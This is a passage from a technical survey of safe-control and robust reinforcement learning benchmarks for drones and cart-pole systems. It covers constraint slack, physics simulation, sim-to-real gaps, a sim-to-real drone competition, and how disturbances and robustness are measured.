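When the reference conflicts with the limits, safe inputs still exist. In other cases no input is safe, such as when a gust leaves the drone unable to stop in time. An optimiser with hard constraints then returns no solution, but the drone still needs a command. Kushwaha and Biron list this infeasibility as an open problem for barrier filters, along with deadlock, in which a filter blocks every action that would make progress.

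The usual remedy for a missing solution is the slack variable from the lowest of the three safety levels, which permits a violation $\epsilon$ at a price. The form of the price matters. Suppose that the target is at 2.5 metres, the ceiling is at 2, and the controller minimises $(z-2.5)^2$ plus the price. With a quadratic price $\rho\epsilon^2$, the best violation is

$$\epsilon = \frac{0.5}{1+\rho},$$

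which is never zero. At $\rho = 9$, the drone hovers 5 centimetres above the ceiling although it could easily stay below. With a linear price $\rho\epsilon$, the violation is exactly zero for any $\rho$ of at least 1. A linear price therefore keeps the limit strict whenever the drone can meet it, provided the price is high enough.

Lagrangian methods make infeasible constraints harder to detect. If no policy can meet the budget, $J_c - d$ stays positive and the multiplier grows without bound, until the reward hardly matters. In the output, this looks the same as slow learning. A benchmark should therefore check that some controller can meet each budget, and papers should report how often an optimiser found no solution and which command the system used instead.

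### Requirements that depend on the past

A constraint $c(x,u) \le 0$ depends only on the current state and input, but some requirements also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a drone may have to land within 60 seconds of a low-battery warning, or stay out of a corridor until a door has closed.

An engineer can often handle these by adding memory to the state. For the battery warning, she adds a timer $\tau$ that starts at the warning, and she requires $\tau - 60 \le 0$ while the drone is in the air. This constraint has the same problem as the ceiling. At 50 seconds, a drone that is 100 metres from its landing pad and flies at 5 m/s still satisfies the constraint, but it needs another 20 seconds to reach the pad. A better constraint limits the sum of the timer and the remaining flight time to 60 seconds.

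A limit on total exposure works similarly. If a drone may spend at most 20 steps above the ceiling in each flight, the suite can add the number of allowed steps remaining to the state and require that it never falls below zero. A limit on every run is stricter than the usual budget, which applies only to the average across runs. Wachi and colleagues relate limits on the total in every run to per-step limits that change over time. Adding the state variable does not enforce the limit, however. One method in *CRAX* gives the policy its remaining budget in this way, but it met even the average budget in only a quarter of the test settings.

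For more complicated rules, researchers use temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually". Software can translate a rule into a small state machine that tracks which parts the robot has completed. It can also build a shield, a filter that blocks any action after which the robot could no longer obey the rule. Kushwaha and Biron point out that shields, like most other filters, need some prior information about the system.

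A benchmark suite has to replace a rule such as "the drone eventually lands" with a deadline. No finite flight can break the original rule, because the drone might still land later. The suite also has to include any timer or counter the rule uses in an RL policy's observations. Otherwise, the policy cannot distinguish a drone with 50 seconds left to land from one in the same place with 5 seconds left.

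## Simulating the robot and checking against hardware

In the examples so far, one short equation has determined how the drone moves. A benchmark suite usually uses a physics engine instead, so its results depend on how closely the simulated motion matches a real robot's.

### What a physics engine adds

The equation for the vertical drone gives only its acceleration. A physics engine starts from a description of each body's mass, shape and joints. It adds up the forces on every body, calculates the accelerations and advances the simulation by a small time step. It also checks which bodies touch and calculates the forces that stop them from passing through each other. An engineer can put a pillar in the drone's path, or push the drone sideways with a gust, without deriving new equations.

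safe-control-gym uses PyBullet, the Python version of the open-source engine Bullet. Yuan and colleagues point out that MuJoCo, the engine behind many RL suites, was not yet fully open source at the time. MuJoCo has since become free and open, and Tayal (2026), in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym*, carried the design of an older PyBullet drone simulator over to it. Tayal considers PyBullet both slower and less accurate than MuJoCo on the same hardware.

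### One control period

Suppose the 1 kg drone is at rest and the controller commands 12 newtons. The controller acts 50 times a second, and the engine takes 1,000 steps a second.

The suite holds the thrust at 12 newtons for the whole 20 milliseconds while the engine takes 20 steps of 1 millisecond. In each step, the engine subtracts the weight from the thrust, raises the speed by 0.00219 m/s, and then raises the height by the new speed times 1 millisecond. After the last step, the suite reads the height and speed, adds any sensor noise, and passes the result to the controller. The simulated clock normally stops while the controller computes the next thrust, however long that takes.

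The steps have to be small because this simple method treats the speed as constant within each one. Under a constant acceleration $a$, a body that starts from rest ends up too far along by

$$\tfrac12\, a\, t\, h$$

after a time $t$, where $h$ is the length of a step. For one second of free fall, the error is 9.8 centimetres with 20-millisecond steps and 0.5 centimetres with 1-millisecond steps. Tayal's simulator uses a more accurate method that evaluates the forces four times per step and makes no error when the acceleration is constant.

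Contact is harder to simulate. If the floor is modelled as a stiff spring that compresses by 0.1 millimetres under the drone's weight, a drone resting on it can vibrate about 50 times a second. The simple method is then unstable with steps longer than 6.4 milliseconds, and at 20 milliseconds the simulated floor would throw the drone into the air. General-purpose engines can avoid such springs by solving for the contact forces iteratively at every step, which takes more computation.

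### How often the controller acts

The control frequency can decide whether a controller works at all. Suppose a controller corrects the vertical speed of the 1 kg drone with 70 newtons of thrust for every 1 m/s of error. The thrust stays constant for a control period $\Delta t$, so each command multiplies the error by

$$1 - \frac{70\,\Delta t}{m}.$$

At 500 Hz, each command multiplies the speed error by 0.86, so the error shrinks smoothly. At 50 Hz the factor is −0.4, so the speed overshoots but settles. At 30 Hz it is −1.33, so the error grows with every command until the motors reach their limits.

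The control frequency also changes what an RL algorithm optimises. The drone that rises at 3 m/s needs about 0.3 seconds to stop. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ceiling crossing 0.3 seconds ahead counts for 86% of an immediate one at 50 Hz, but only 22% at 500 Hz. Raising the control frequency without adjusting the discount factor therefore makes the policy more short-sighted.

A suitable frequency depends on what the controller commands. For Crazyflow, the drone simulator introduced earlier, Schuck and colleagues recommend 500 Hz for a controller that sets thrust and turning forces. They recommend 250 Hz for one that sets thrust and rotation speeds, and 50 Hz for one that sets only thrust and tilt, because a faster controller on board the drone then handles the lower-level control. Readers therefore need to know the type of command to judge whether a paper's reported frequency is suitable.

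### Planning and testing on the same equations

Simulating the drone with the controller's own equations instead of the engine would make MPC look better than it does on a real drone, and a safety margin would seem to reduce performance for no benefit, though the simulation would be simpler. A prior model that matches the simulation exactly causes the same problem.

The stopping distance shows how this can mislead. In the textbook equation, the motors go from hovering thrust to zero at once, and a drone rising at 3 m/s stops within 46 centimetres. Real rotors take time to slow down. If the thrust decays with a time constant $\tau$, the drone needs approximately

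$$\frac{\dot z^2}{2g} + \dot z\,\tau - \frac{g\tau^2}{2}.$$

Tayal suggests training with motor lags between 5 and 50 milliseconds. The extra distance is 1.5 centimetres at 5 milliseconds and 14 centimetres at 50. A controller that brakes at the last moment its equations allow would stay below the ceiling when simulated with those equations, but would cross it by up to 14 centimetres on a drone with these lags, even if the equations used the right mass.

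A separate physics engine doesn't solve this by itself. If the suite applies the commanded thrust directly to a rigid body, the engine computes nearly the same motion as the equation. Tayal's simulator has a mode that integrates the equations directly, to check the engine against them. The useful differences come from effects added on purpose, such as the air drag, extra lift near the ground, and downward wake of other drones in Tayal's simulator. By Tayal's formula, a small drone hovering 1 metre above another pushes it down with a force of about 29% of the lower drone's weight.

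### How fast the suites run

Yuan and colleagues reported that one instance of safe-control-gym collected data 10 to 20 times faster than real time, with the physics at 1,000 Hz. In their repository's laptop figures, with the default constraints and disturbances on, the cart-pole ran at 22.4 times real time and the planar quadrotor at 7.6 times. The quadrotor simulation therefore handled about 380 commands a second, so a million control steps would take about 44 minutes.

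Newer suites are much faster when they simulate many robots at once. *CRAX* compares its speed with that of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine, using three tasks that both include. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few robots, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 robots. CRAX kept getting faster up to thousands of robots.

| Suite | Machine | Highest reported speed |
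|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym, quadrotor | laptop, one instance | about 460 control steps/s, or 9,300 physics steps/s |
| Safety-Gymnasium | server | 3,000 to 20,000 steps/s |
| CRAX | the same server | 340,000 (humanoid) to about 1 million steps/s |
| Crazyflow | four data-centre graphics processors | 4.4 billion steps/s |

Only the Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX rows can be compared fairly, and CRAX's peak speed is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's. The other rows come from tests on different machines with different robots, and a step can cover a different amount of simulated time in each suite.

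A slow benchmark suite makes a published ranking more likely to be due to chance, because most groups would run fewer repetitions to save time. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and its developers estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year. When the developers trained each method with different random seeds, the 95% confidence interval around the final score extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

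### What compiling for a graphics processor changes

CRAX and Crazyflow use JAX, a Python library that records a calculation and compiles it into one program. The program can simulate thousands of copies of the robot at once and update the policy without returning to Python between steps. Simulating many copies at once suits a graphics processor, which is good at doing the same arithmetic on many sets of numbers.

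Using JAX also restricts what the simulator can contain. JAX requires the size of every array to be fixed before the program runs, which is awkward when the amount of data changes from step to step. Schuck and colleagues had to write their camera simulation in another framework for this reason. CRAX relies on MJX, the JAX version of MuJoCo, which does not yet support some of the collision types that ordinary MuJoCo does. Tayal leaves the detailed visual shapes out of the compiled drone model because compiling them would take too long.

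RL gains the most because it can use thousands of copies at once. A conventional MPC controller flying one drone gains little, because it spends much of its time on its own optimisation. Control methods that sample many plans do benefit. Schuck and colleagues built a controller that sends 50 commands a second and simulates 500,000 possible flights before each one. Each flight is 25 steps long, so the controller needs 625 million simulated steps a second. It does not need derivatives or a simplified model.

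### Two models of the same drone

Crazyflow offers a detailed model and a simple one. Both describe the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone.

The detailed model follows from first principles. Its 17 state variables include the speeds of the four rotors, and the thrust of each rotor is a quadratic function of its speed $\Omega$. The rotor follows its command $\Omega_{\text{cmd}}$ with a delay:

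$$\dot\Omega = c_v(\Omega_{\text{cmd}} - \Omega) + c_d(\Omega_{\text{cmd}}^2 - \Omega^2)$$

The coefficients $c_v$ and $c_d$ have one pair of values for speeding up and another for slowing down, because typical drone electronics speed the rotor up but don't actively brake it. The model also includes air drag and the torque that an accelerating rotor exerts on the frame. Schuck and colleagues used a force sensor to measure thrust with several motors and batteries, and estimated the inertia and drag from flight data.

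The simple model leaves out the rotors and treats the drone and its onboard controller as one system. The input is a desired thrust $f_{\text{cmd}}$ and a desired set of tilt and heading angles $\Psi_{\text{cmd}}$, and the drone approaches both with a delay:

$$\dot f = c_\tau(f_{\text{cmd}} - f), \qquad \ddot\Psi = c_1\Psi + c_2\dot\Psi + c_3\Psi_{\text{cmd}}$$

Fitting the model's coefficients takes less than four minutes of flight data. Schuck and colleagues did this for a 2.2 kg commercial drone outdoors, using satellite navigation instead of a laboratory tracking system. The fit holds for only one onboard controller, so the model has to be fitted again if that controller changes. A policy that commands the rotors directly can't use the model.

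Neither model has to solve for contact forces, which makes the simulator's gradients more stable. PPO learned to follow a slow looping path in 1.61 seconds of training, using two million simulated steps. A method that differentiates through the simulator took about as long but needed only 100,000 steps. On the real drone, the PPO policy had a tracking error of 15.9 millimetres, compared with 8.7 millimetres for the gradient-based policy.

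In one test, the researchers threw a drone into the air and trained a recovery policy for it in flight. Training took 0.37 seconds, and the policy recovered the drone in 17 of 20 throws. It succeeded in 16 of 20 after the researchers removed a propeller guard and fitted a lighter battery, changes that were not included in the simulation.

### Measuring the gap to real flights

To measure how closely a simulator matches reality, Schuck and colleagues flew a Crazyflie along a path and simulated the same flight with the same controller. They report the root mean square distance between the real and simulated positions, averaged over five flights. On a fast circle with a lap time of 3.5 seconds, the gap was 60.0 millimetres for Crazyflow's detailed model and 122.0 millimetres for gym-pybullet-drones, an older Toronto simulator that, like safe-control-gym, uses PyBullet. These figures come from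 the October 2026 version of the paper. The June version gave 59.6 and 125.3 millimetres.

On the four test paths, the gap for Crazyflow's detailed model was 38% to 52% as large as the older simulator's. But the follow-up tests suggest that the choice of simulator is not the main reason for the difference. The table gives the gaps in millimetres.

| Path (lap time) | gym-pybullet-drones, default | gym-pybullet-drones, newly measured drag | Crazyflow, simple model |
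|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (9 s) | 47.1 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Circle (3.5 s) | 122.0 | 41.2 | 19.1 |
| Looping path (10 s) | 19.4 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| Looping path (5.5 s) | 40.1 | 25.9 | 20.8 |

The old simulator, corrected only with a drag model measured on the actual drone, matched the real drone's fast circular flight more closely than Crazyflow's detailed model did (an error of 41.2 millimetres against 60.0). Crazyflow's simple model was closer still. A suite with a working engine may therefore gain more from a few careful measurements than from a new engine.

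Some omissions matter much more than others. Two other simulators, Flightmare and Learning to Fly, leave out the torque from accelerating rotors, and in both, the simulated drone crashed on the fast circle, which the real drone completed. By contrast, including the difference between how rotors speed up and slow down hardly changed the gap between simulation and hardware.

A simulator's timing can matter as much as its physics. CrazySim runs the drone's real onboard software alongside a simulated drone. The simulation ran slightly slower than real time while the onboard software kept its own clock, so measurements and commands arrived at the wrong moments. In a corrected version of CrazySim, undoing only the clock correction doubled the gap on the fast circle, from 125 to 251 millimetres.

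These tests cover only smooth paths without contact. The controller also pulled the real and simulated drones towards the same path, which probably hides part of the error in the physics. The figures still help in interpreting a benchmark. On the slow looping path, an MPC controller had a tracking error of 14.2 millimetres on the real drone, only 1.7 millimetres less than PPO's. For that type of drone, the simple model's gap between simulated and real flight on the same path was about 10 millimetres. A simulator with that gap can't reliably rank two controllers that close together, unless its errors affect both equally.

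### A competition that ended on a real drone

The best evidence on whether rankings in simulation match rankings on hardware comes from the Safe Robot Learning Competition at the 2022 IROS robotics conference. In *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe how they ran it. Each team developed a controller in safe-control-gym and submitted the code, which the organisers then used to fly a Crazyflie in Toronto.

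The drone had to pass through a series of gates in order, avoid obstacles and stop at a target. The controller received the approximate position of the next gate, and its exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it. Thirty times a second, it sent commands such as positions and velocities to the drone's onboard controller. The organisers built that onboard software into the simulation, so the same code could run in simulation and with the real drone without changes. Before the event, they flew seven test controllers 30 times each and found that the simulated and real paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

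A run with any collision or constraint violation did not count as a success. In each round, the three best teams received 20, 10 and 5 points for safety and flight time, and another 20, 10 and 5 for using little flight data and computing time. The table shows how the three finalists ranked on safety and flight time.

| Round | What differed from the nominal task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
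| Level 0 | nothing | USTC | Ekuflie | H² |
| Level 1 | mass and inertia | USTC | Ekuflie | H² |
| Level 2 | also positions of gates and obstacles | Ekuflie | H² | USTC |
| Level 3 | as level 2, with new values every episode | Ekuflie | H² | USTC |
| Hardware | real drone, shifted gates and obstacles | H² | USTC | Ekuflie |

No simulated level predicted the winner on hardware. At each level, only one of the three pairs of teams finished in the same order as on the real drone, which is slightly worse than guessing.

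The likely reason is computing time. Ekuflie, a team from an Argentine robotics company, used a form of MPC that solved a nonlinear optimisation problem at every step. The simulation paused during each calculation, but a real drone keeps flying. In 100 simulated runs of level 3, Ekuflie's flights took 10 to 11.5 seconds. On the real drone, its controller switched to a more cautious mode, and the flight took about 21 seconds. The team from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) slowed from at most 12.5 seconds in simulation to 15.9 seconds on the real drone. H², three engineers from Singapore, joined the gates with polynomial curves that take almost no time to compute, and needed about 11 seconds in both settings.

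Ekuflie dropped to last place although its real flights matched their simulations more closely than the other teams' did, so the physics was not the main problem. According to the organisers, all three solutions also transferred well in terms of safety. In this case, staying within the limits carried over from simulation better than the ranking by speed did.

Results from three teams on one course can't establish a general rule, and they provide little evidence about RL in particular. All three finalists relied on planned paths. The only learned component was USTC's neural network, which estimated the drone's mass error from its height during the first few seconds of flight. In a survey, participants rated the competition's relevance to robotics at 4.5 out of 5 but its relevance to learning at only 3.1. One participant objected that the scoring penalised time spent on learning.

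The efficiency points also determined who won. H² came first with 150 points, ahead of Ekuflie with 115 and USTC with 85, but 100 of H²'s points were for efficiency. On safety and flight time alone, Ekuflie would have won with 65 points, and H² would have come last with 50.

A suite can remove the timing problem by letting the simulated clock run while the controller computes. Suppose a controller has to act every 33 milliseconds but needs 50 to find a command. The suite would keep applying the previous command for the extra 17 milliseconds, as a real drone would. Teetaert and colleagues planned strict time limits for later versions. When computing time counts, the result depends on the computer, so researchers would have to name the one they used, and they would need a common machine or a fixed allowance for computing time to compare results.

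### Faster flights and larger errors

Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* that the organisers reused the system for university courses. In Toronto, eight student teams had two weeks to write a path planner in simulation, and all eight completed the course with a real drone. But the gap between simulation and hardware grew as the students tried to fly faster, and some aggressive flights that had succeeded in simulation ended in crashes. The organisers plan to add warnings for flights that approach the limits of what the simulation represents.

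They also flew five teams' planners on a real drone, five times each. The drone was about 9 centimetres from its simulated position on average, but the largest error in a flight averaged about 31 centimetres. The largest error matters more for a safety benchmark, because a drone that clears a pillar by 20 centimetres in simulation could still hit it in a typical flight, even though that margin is more than twice the average error.

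## Injecting disturbances and measuring robustness

Careful measurement can make a simulated drone more like a real one, but the real drone may still carry a heavier battery, fly in wind or have a poor height sensor. A benchmark suite needs a way to introduce such differences on purpose and measure how well each controller performs under them.

### Where a disturbance can enter

Yuan and colleagues let users disturb safe-control-gym in several places, and each stands for a different kind of fault.

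| What the suite changes | Real fault | When the value changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | a launch that leaves the drone tilted or out of position | once per episode |
| Mass, inertia or pole length | a payload, a new battery, a measuring error | once per episode |
| Input | a worn motor, a chipped propeller | during the flight |
| Measurement | sensor noise, drift, a single wrong reading | during the flight |
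| External force | wind, a knock | during the flight |
| External force chosen by an adversary | the most harmful gust of a given strength | during the flight, in response to the drone |

There are three types of disturbance to the input and the measurements. White noise takes a new random value at every time step, a step disturbance switches on and stays on, and an impulse lasts only briefly.

The shape of a disturbance can matter more than its size. If the 1 kg drone flies for 5 seconds at 50 commands a second without feedback, white noise on the thrust with a standard deviation of 1 newton changes its speed by about 0.02 m/s per step. These changes partly cancel, so after 250 steps the speed is typically off by 0.32 m/s. A constant error of 1 newton, which a worn motor might cause, would leave the speed off by 5 m/s.

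The effect of noise also depends on the control frequency. If the suite draws one noise value per command, the same standard deviation at 500 Hz leaves a speed error of only 0.10 m/s, because each value acts for a shorter time. Readers therefore can't interpret "input noise of 1 newton" without knowing at least the control frequency and how often the noise is drawn.

A benchmark suite should disturb the controller's measurements but not its targets. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, perturbs the observed state of the hands and keys but leaves the fingering targets unchanged. A drone suite should likewise add noise to the height reading and not to the target height, or a controller that perfectly tracks the target it is given will score poorly.

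The table leaves out delay, which can greatly reduce performance. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the best robust RL policies on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Delaying the commands by 8 to 16 milliseconds lowered their scores by about two thirds. *RobustRLlib* also includes errors in the reward signal, which can affect only a controller that is still learning, not LQR or a trained policy.

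### The same gusts for every controller

If one drone meets a strong gust just below the ceiling and another flies in calm air, the difference in their scores is a poor measure of how their controllers compare. Every controller should therefore face the same sequence of disturbances. Software can repeat the sequence by using the same seed for each controller, a seed being a number that fixes the output of a random number generator.

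Setting one seed at the start of the experiment does not guarantee that two controllers face the same disturbances. Suppose controller A crashes after 10 steps of its first flight, while controller B completes all 250. If the suite draws one random number per step, A starts its second flight with the 11th number and B with the 251st, so they meet different gusts from then on. A policy that draws its own random numbers from the same generator causes the same problem.

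A benchmark should seed each episode separately and give the disturbances their own random number generator. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on data-driven MPC, fixes the seed and isolates the random stream this way. Chen and colleagues go further and give each disturbance its own stream, so that adding sensor noise does not change the wind. Another group can repeat their test from the seven entries they use to describe each disturbance: where it enters, which quantity it changes, how the suite constructs it, its size, how often its value is redrawn, an optional schedule and the seed.

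Fixing the random seed does not guarantee that an adversary will apply the same disturbances to every controller, because its forces depend on what the drone does. Reusing one trained adversary for every controller is also unfair, since an adversary that has learned to exploit the weaknesses of a PPO policy may be fairly harmless to MPC. Training a new adversary against each controller, with the same force limit and amount of training, is probably better.

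### Two meanings of robustness

In control theory, robustness means a guarantee that holds for every disturbance in a bounded set $\mathbb D$, like the hard constraints of Level III safety. In RL, researchers more often sample disturbances from a distribution $\mathcal W$ and report the average performance, $\mathbb E_{w \sim \mathcal W}[J]$. Some RL work aims for the worst case, but it usually searches for that case instead of proving a bound. Brunke and colleagues note that an early robust RL method gave the same answers as robust control theory on linear systems. Later methods mostly dropped the assumptions behind that result and so lost the guarantees.

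The two definitions can rank the same controllers differently. Suppose the drone weighs 1 kg on nine flights out of ten and carries a 0.4 kg payload on the tenth. Both controllers use proportional-derivative feedback with a proportional gain of 19.62 newtons per metre of height error. Controller A assumes a mass of 1 kg, and controller B assumes 1.2 kg. As before, the drone settles where the feedback offsets the error in the assumed weight, which is 5 centimetres off target for every 0.1 kg of error in the assumed mass.

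| | Error at 1.0 kg | Error at 1.4 kg | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0 cm | 20 cm | 2 cm | 20 cm |
| Controller B | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |

A is five times better on average, but B is twice as good in the worst case. If there is a shelf 15 centimetres below the target height, the drone hits it on every flight with a payload when using A. The average also depends on how often the drone carries the payload. If it did so more than half the time, B would be better on both measures.

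### Curves, grids and regions

A degradation curve shows how performance changes as a disturbance grows. For example, on a plot of error against mass, controller A has lower error below 1.1 kg and controller B has lower error above it. A hits the shelf at 1.3 kg and B at 1.5 kg. A test at a single mass would not show where the ranking changes or the mass at which each controller starts hitting the shelf.

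The curve should show actual errors as well as the percentage of performance lost. A controller that always hovers half a metre off target has a flat percentage curve despite its poor accuracy.

Computing a curve for one quantity takes little compute. Testing ten values of the pole length with 20 five-second runs each takes 1,000 seconds of simulated time, or about 45 seconds on a laptop at the cart-pole speed reported for safe-control-gym. But faults can combine, so a worst-case test needs a grid over several quantities. A grid with ten values each for the two masses and the pole length takes about 74 minutes per controller, and a grid over six quantities takes about 52 days.

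*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides such grids for six simulated robots, with up to three physical parameters each, and reports the worst and average results. For more parameters, researchers can use an optimiser to search for bad combinations. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses an evolutionary search and keeps a plain grid as a safe check on that search.

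Neither approach proves anything about untested combinations, so the true worst case may be worse than the worst result found. A guarantee usually overstates the worst case, because the proof has to cover disturbances that may never occur together. If the proof's assumptions hold, the true worst case lies between the worst result found and the guaranteed bound.

The region of attraction measures robustness to the starting state. It is the set of states from which the controlled system returns to its target. Suppose that the cart-pole has a total mass $M$ of 1.1 kg and can push the cart with at most 2 newtons. From the equations of motion, a pole that starts at rest will fall whatever the controller does if its lean exceeds

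$$\theta_{\max} = \arctan\frac{F_{\max}}{Mg} = \arctan\frac{2}{1.1 \times 9.81} \approx 10.5°.$$

A controller's region can at best reach this limit, and a poor controller's region will be much smaller. If a steady wind pushes the cart to the left with 0.5 newtons, only 1.5 newtons remain to bring a right-leaning pole upright, so the limit on that side falls to 7.9 degrees, while the limit on the other side rises to 13 degrees.

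Simulation can map the region by trying many starting states. Testing 20 values for each of the cart-pole's four state variables takes 160,000 runs, or about ten hours. The same test would take about 16 months for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables.

If the equations are known, a Lyapunov function gives a much faster way to estimate the region of attraction. Any region bounded by a constant value of the function belongs to the region of attraction if the function falls at every step inside it until the system reaches the target. The estimate is often too small because it depends on the shape of the chosen function. Brunke and colleagues describe more flexible versions that use a neural network to recover more of the true region.

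### Training against disturbances

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to make an RL policy more robust. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for physical parameters, such as mass, from a fixed range. Any RL algorithm can then train as usual.

The result depends on the distribution. Suppose a policy has the same form as controllers A and B and can learn only which mass to assume. If training minimises the average squared error over the flights above, the policy will learn to assume the average mass, 1.04 kg. The drone then hovers 2 centimetres too high without the payload and 18 centimetres too low with it, so it still hits the shelf. Randomisation gives little protection against a rare fault unless the designer makes the fault common in training.

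Adversarial training targets the worst case instead. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second policy applies bounded forces to the robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The two policies train in turns:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\bar\pi}\; \mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the robot's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's. The bound on the force matters a great deal. If the drone's motors can produce at most twice its weight, an adversary that may push down with more than the drone's weight can always force it to the ground, and the drone can learn nothing useful.

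In the payload example, an adversary that chooses the mass would pick 1.4 kg against controller A. If the policy then trains until it assumes 1.4 kg, the adversary will switch to 1 kg, and the two may keep switching in response to each other. The policy's best worst-case choice is to assume 1.2 kg, where both masses do equal harm, but training in turns may never settle there. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) makes a related point, predicting that RARL will be unstable because each policy has to learn while its opponent keeps changing.

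*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) introduced a remedy called RAP, which trains several adversaries and picks one at random for each run. A policy that adapts too closely to one adversary becomes vulnerable to another. With one adversary for each mass, the policy in the example would have to handle both masses.

Zouitine and colleagues compared several of these methods on five robots while varying three physical parameters. The methods all build on TD3, a standard RL algorithm. M2TD3, the method from the 2022 paper, searches for the parameter values under which the current policy performs worst. NR-MDP mixes an adversary's commands with the policy's own. In each column, ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

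| Method | Worst case on the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

As in the payload example, the ranking changes with the measure. M2TD3 has the best worst-case score and domain randomisation has the best average, while RARL beats ordinary TD3 on one measure and loses on the other. The worst-case scores are weaker evidence because they varied about as much between training runs as between methods.

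### The 2022 cart-pole experiment

Few robustness tests include controllers from both fields. In the published 2022 version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues compared five on cart-pole balancing: LQR, GP-MPC, ordinary PPO, PPO trained with random pole lengths, and RAP trained against disturbances to the input. They varied the pole's length in one test and the strength of white noise on the input in the other.

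RAP was robust to input noise, which was similar to what it had trained for, but less robust to changes in pole length. Training with random pole lengths made PPO more robust. The model-based controllers, LQR and GP-MPC, seemed less affected by a wrong pole length than the model-free RL policies. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalize to similar systems.

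Under input noise, the model-based controllers had no such advantage. (The paper calls them "no less resilient" than PPO or RAP, but its explanation makes sense only if they were no more resilient.) GP-MPC may have lost performance because it ran at a lower control frequency to save computing time, which let the noise build up between commands. If so, the test partly measured the optimiser's speed, and a faster optimiser might change the result.

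The experiment covers one system, one task and two disturbances, so it can't settle which field produces more robust controllers. But it shows why a suite needs several kinds of disturbance, since RAP would have looked generally robust if it had been tested only with input noise.

Later evidence also suggests that the label "robust" is a poor predictor of how well a method handles disturbances. *DR-SAC* (2025) tested RL methods on a cart-pole with random actions and sensor noise, and its own distributionally robust version of SAC did best overall. But on a simulated moon lander, an existing robust method called RFQI did worse than the ordinary algorithm it was based on.

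### What the large robustness suites found

Google's realworldrl-suite, from 2020, was an early attempt to collect such faults in one place. Besides adding noise and changing physical parameters, it varies the starting state and can combine several faults at once. According to Chen and colleagues, it was also tested with delays, but not with any algorithm designed for robustness. Yuan and colleagues point out that it lacks the standard Gym interface.

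*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a much wider choice, with over sixty tasks that include robot arms, humanoids, safe RL and teams of robots. The suite can disturb the observed state and reward, the action, and the environment. Disturbances can come from random noise, an adversary, or changes to the robot's body or surroundings, though not every task supports every kind. Users can also choose whether disturbances occur at every step, at intervals or only in some episodes.

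One of the suite's two test procedures applies the disturbance during both training and testing, and the other applies it only after training. The usual score is the reward in the environment where the policy has to work. Gu and colleagues mention worst-case and risk-based scores as alternatives.

On a simulated running robot, PPO's reward fell quickly as Gaussian noise on the state or action grew, especially when the noise appeared only after training. OMPO, which is designed for changing dynamics, also lost much of its reward when gravity and wind varied or the robot's body changed shape. The safe RL method CRPO got worse quickly under disturbances, but a related method, PCRPO, did better with some disturbance in training than with none.

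Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as an adversary. They gave it the robot's state and reward and asked it to return a slightly altered state. These altered states hurt PPO more than uniform random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. The single-robot experiments used only three training runs per method, so small differences between methods mean little. All the baselines came from RL, and the suite has no symbolic model for a control method to use.

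The largest comparison so far, by Chen and colleagues (October 2026), covers 23 RL algorithms, 17 of them robust, and 273 disturbance settings. In the main test, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest of four disturbance levels, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. At the most severe level, the lead was 5.1 points, and both groups had lost much of their score. Methods did not reliably do best under the disturbance they were designed for.

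Combined faults reduced performance more than any single fault. Two of the strongest methods fell below half their undisturbed score when several faults acted together. Testing one fault at a time will therefore overstate how robust controllers are.

A policy can also score well under disturbances while behaving unsafely. In one test, a robot arm had to open a drawer under conditions outside its training range. PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method designed to be both robust and safe. But SPiDR stayed within the joint-strain budget in 84% of episodes, and PPO in none. Suites should plot both reward and constraint violations against the size of the disturbance.

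### Tuning to the published disturbances

Once a suite publishes its disturbances, designers can prepare for exactly those. Suppose it tests the drone at 1.0 and 1.4 kg. A third controller, C, could use the first second of flight to work out which mass the drone has, then apply the hovering thrust stored for that mass. It would have no error at either mass and beat both A and B. At 1.2 kg, however, it would settle 10 centimetres off target whichever thrust it picked, while B would have no error.

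Anyone who adjusts a controller until its benchmark score stops improving is fitting it to the test, even without cheating. Zouitine and colleagues expected domain randomisation to get the best average score because it trains on the same uniform range of parameters that the average covers.

Researchers usually hold some disturbances back from training and use them for testing. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its main score as the average reward under disturbances absent from training. Chen and colleagues trained some policies for a humanoid robot with body masses between 0.7 and 1.3 times the normal value and delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, then tested them at 1.5 times the normal mass and at a delay of 80 milliseconds.

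Whether a test condition is unseen depends on how the method was trained. In the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, SAC with domain randomisation trained on several robots with gravity up to 10% above or below normal. The mildest test level used those same two limits, so only the harder levels were new to this method, whereas all levels were new to ordinary SAC. Papers should therefore list each method's training range next to the test values.

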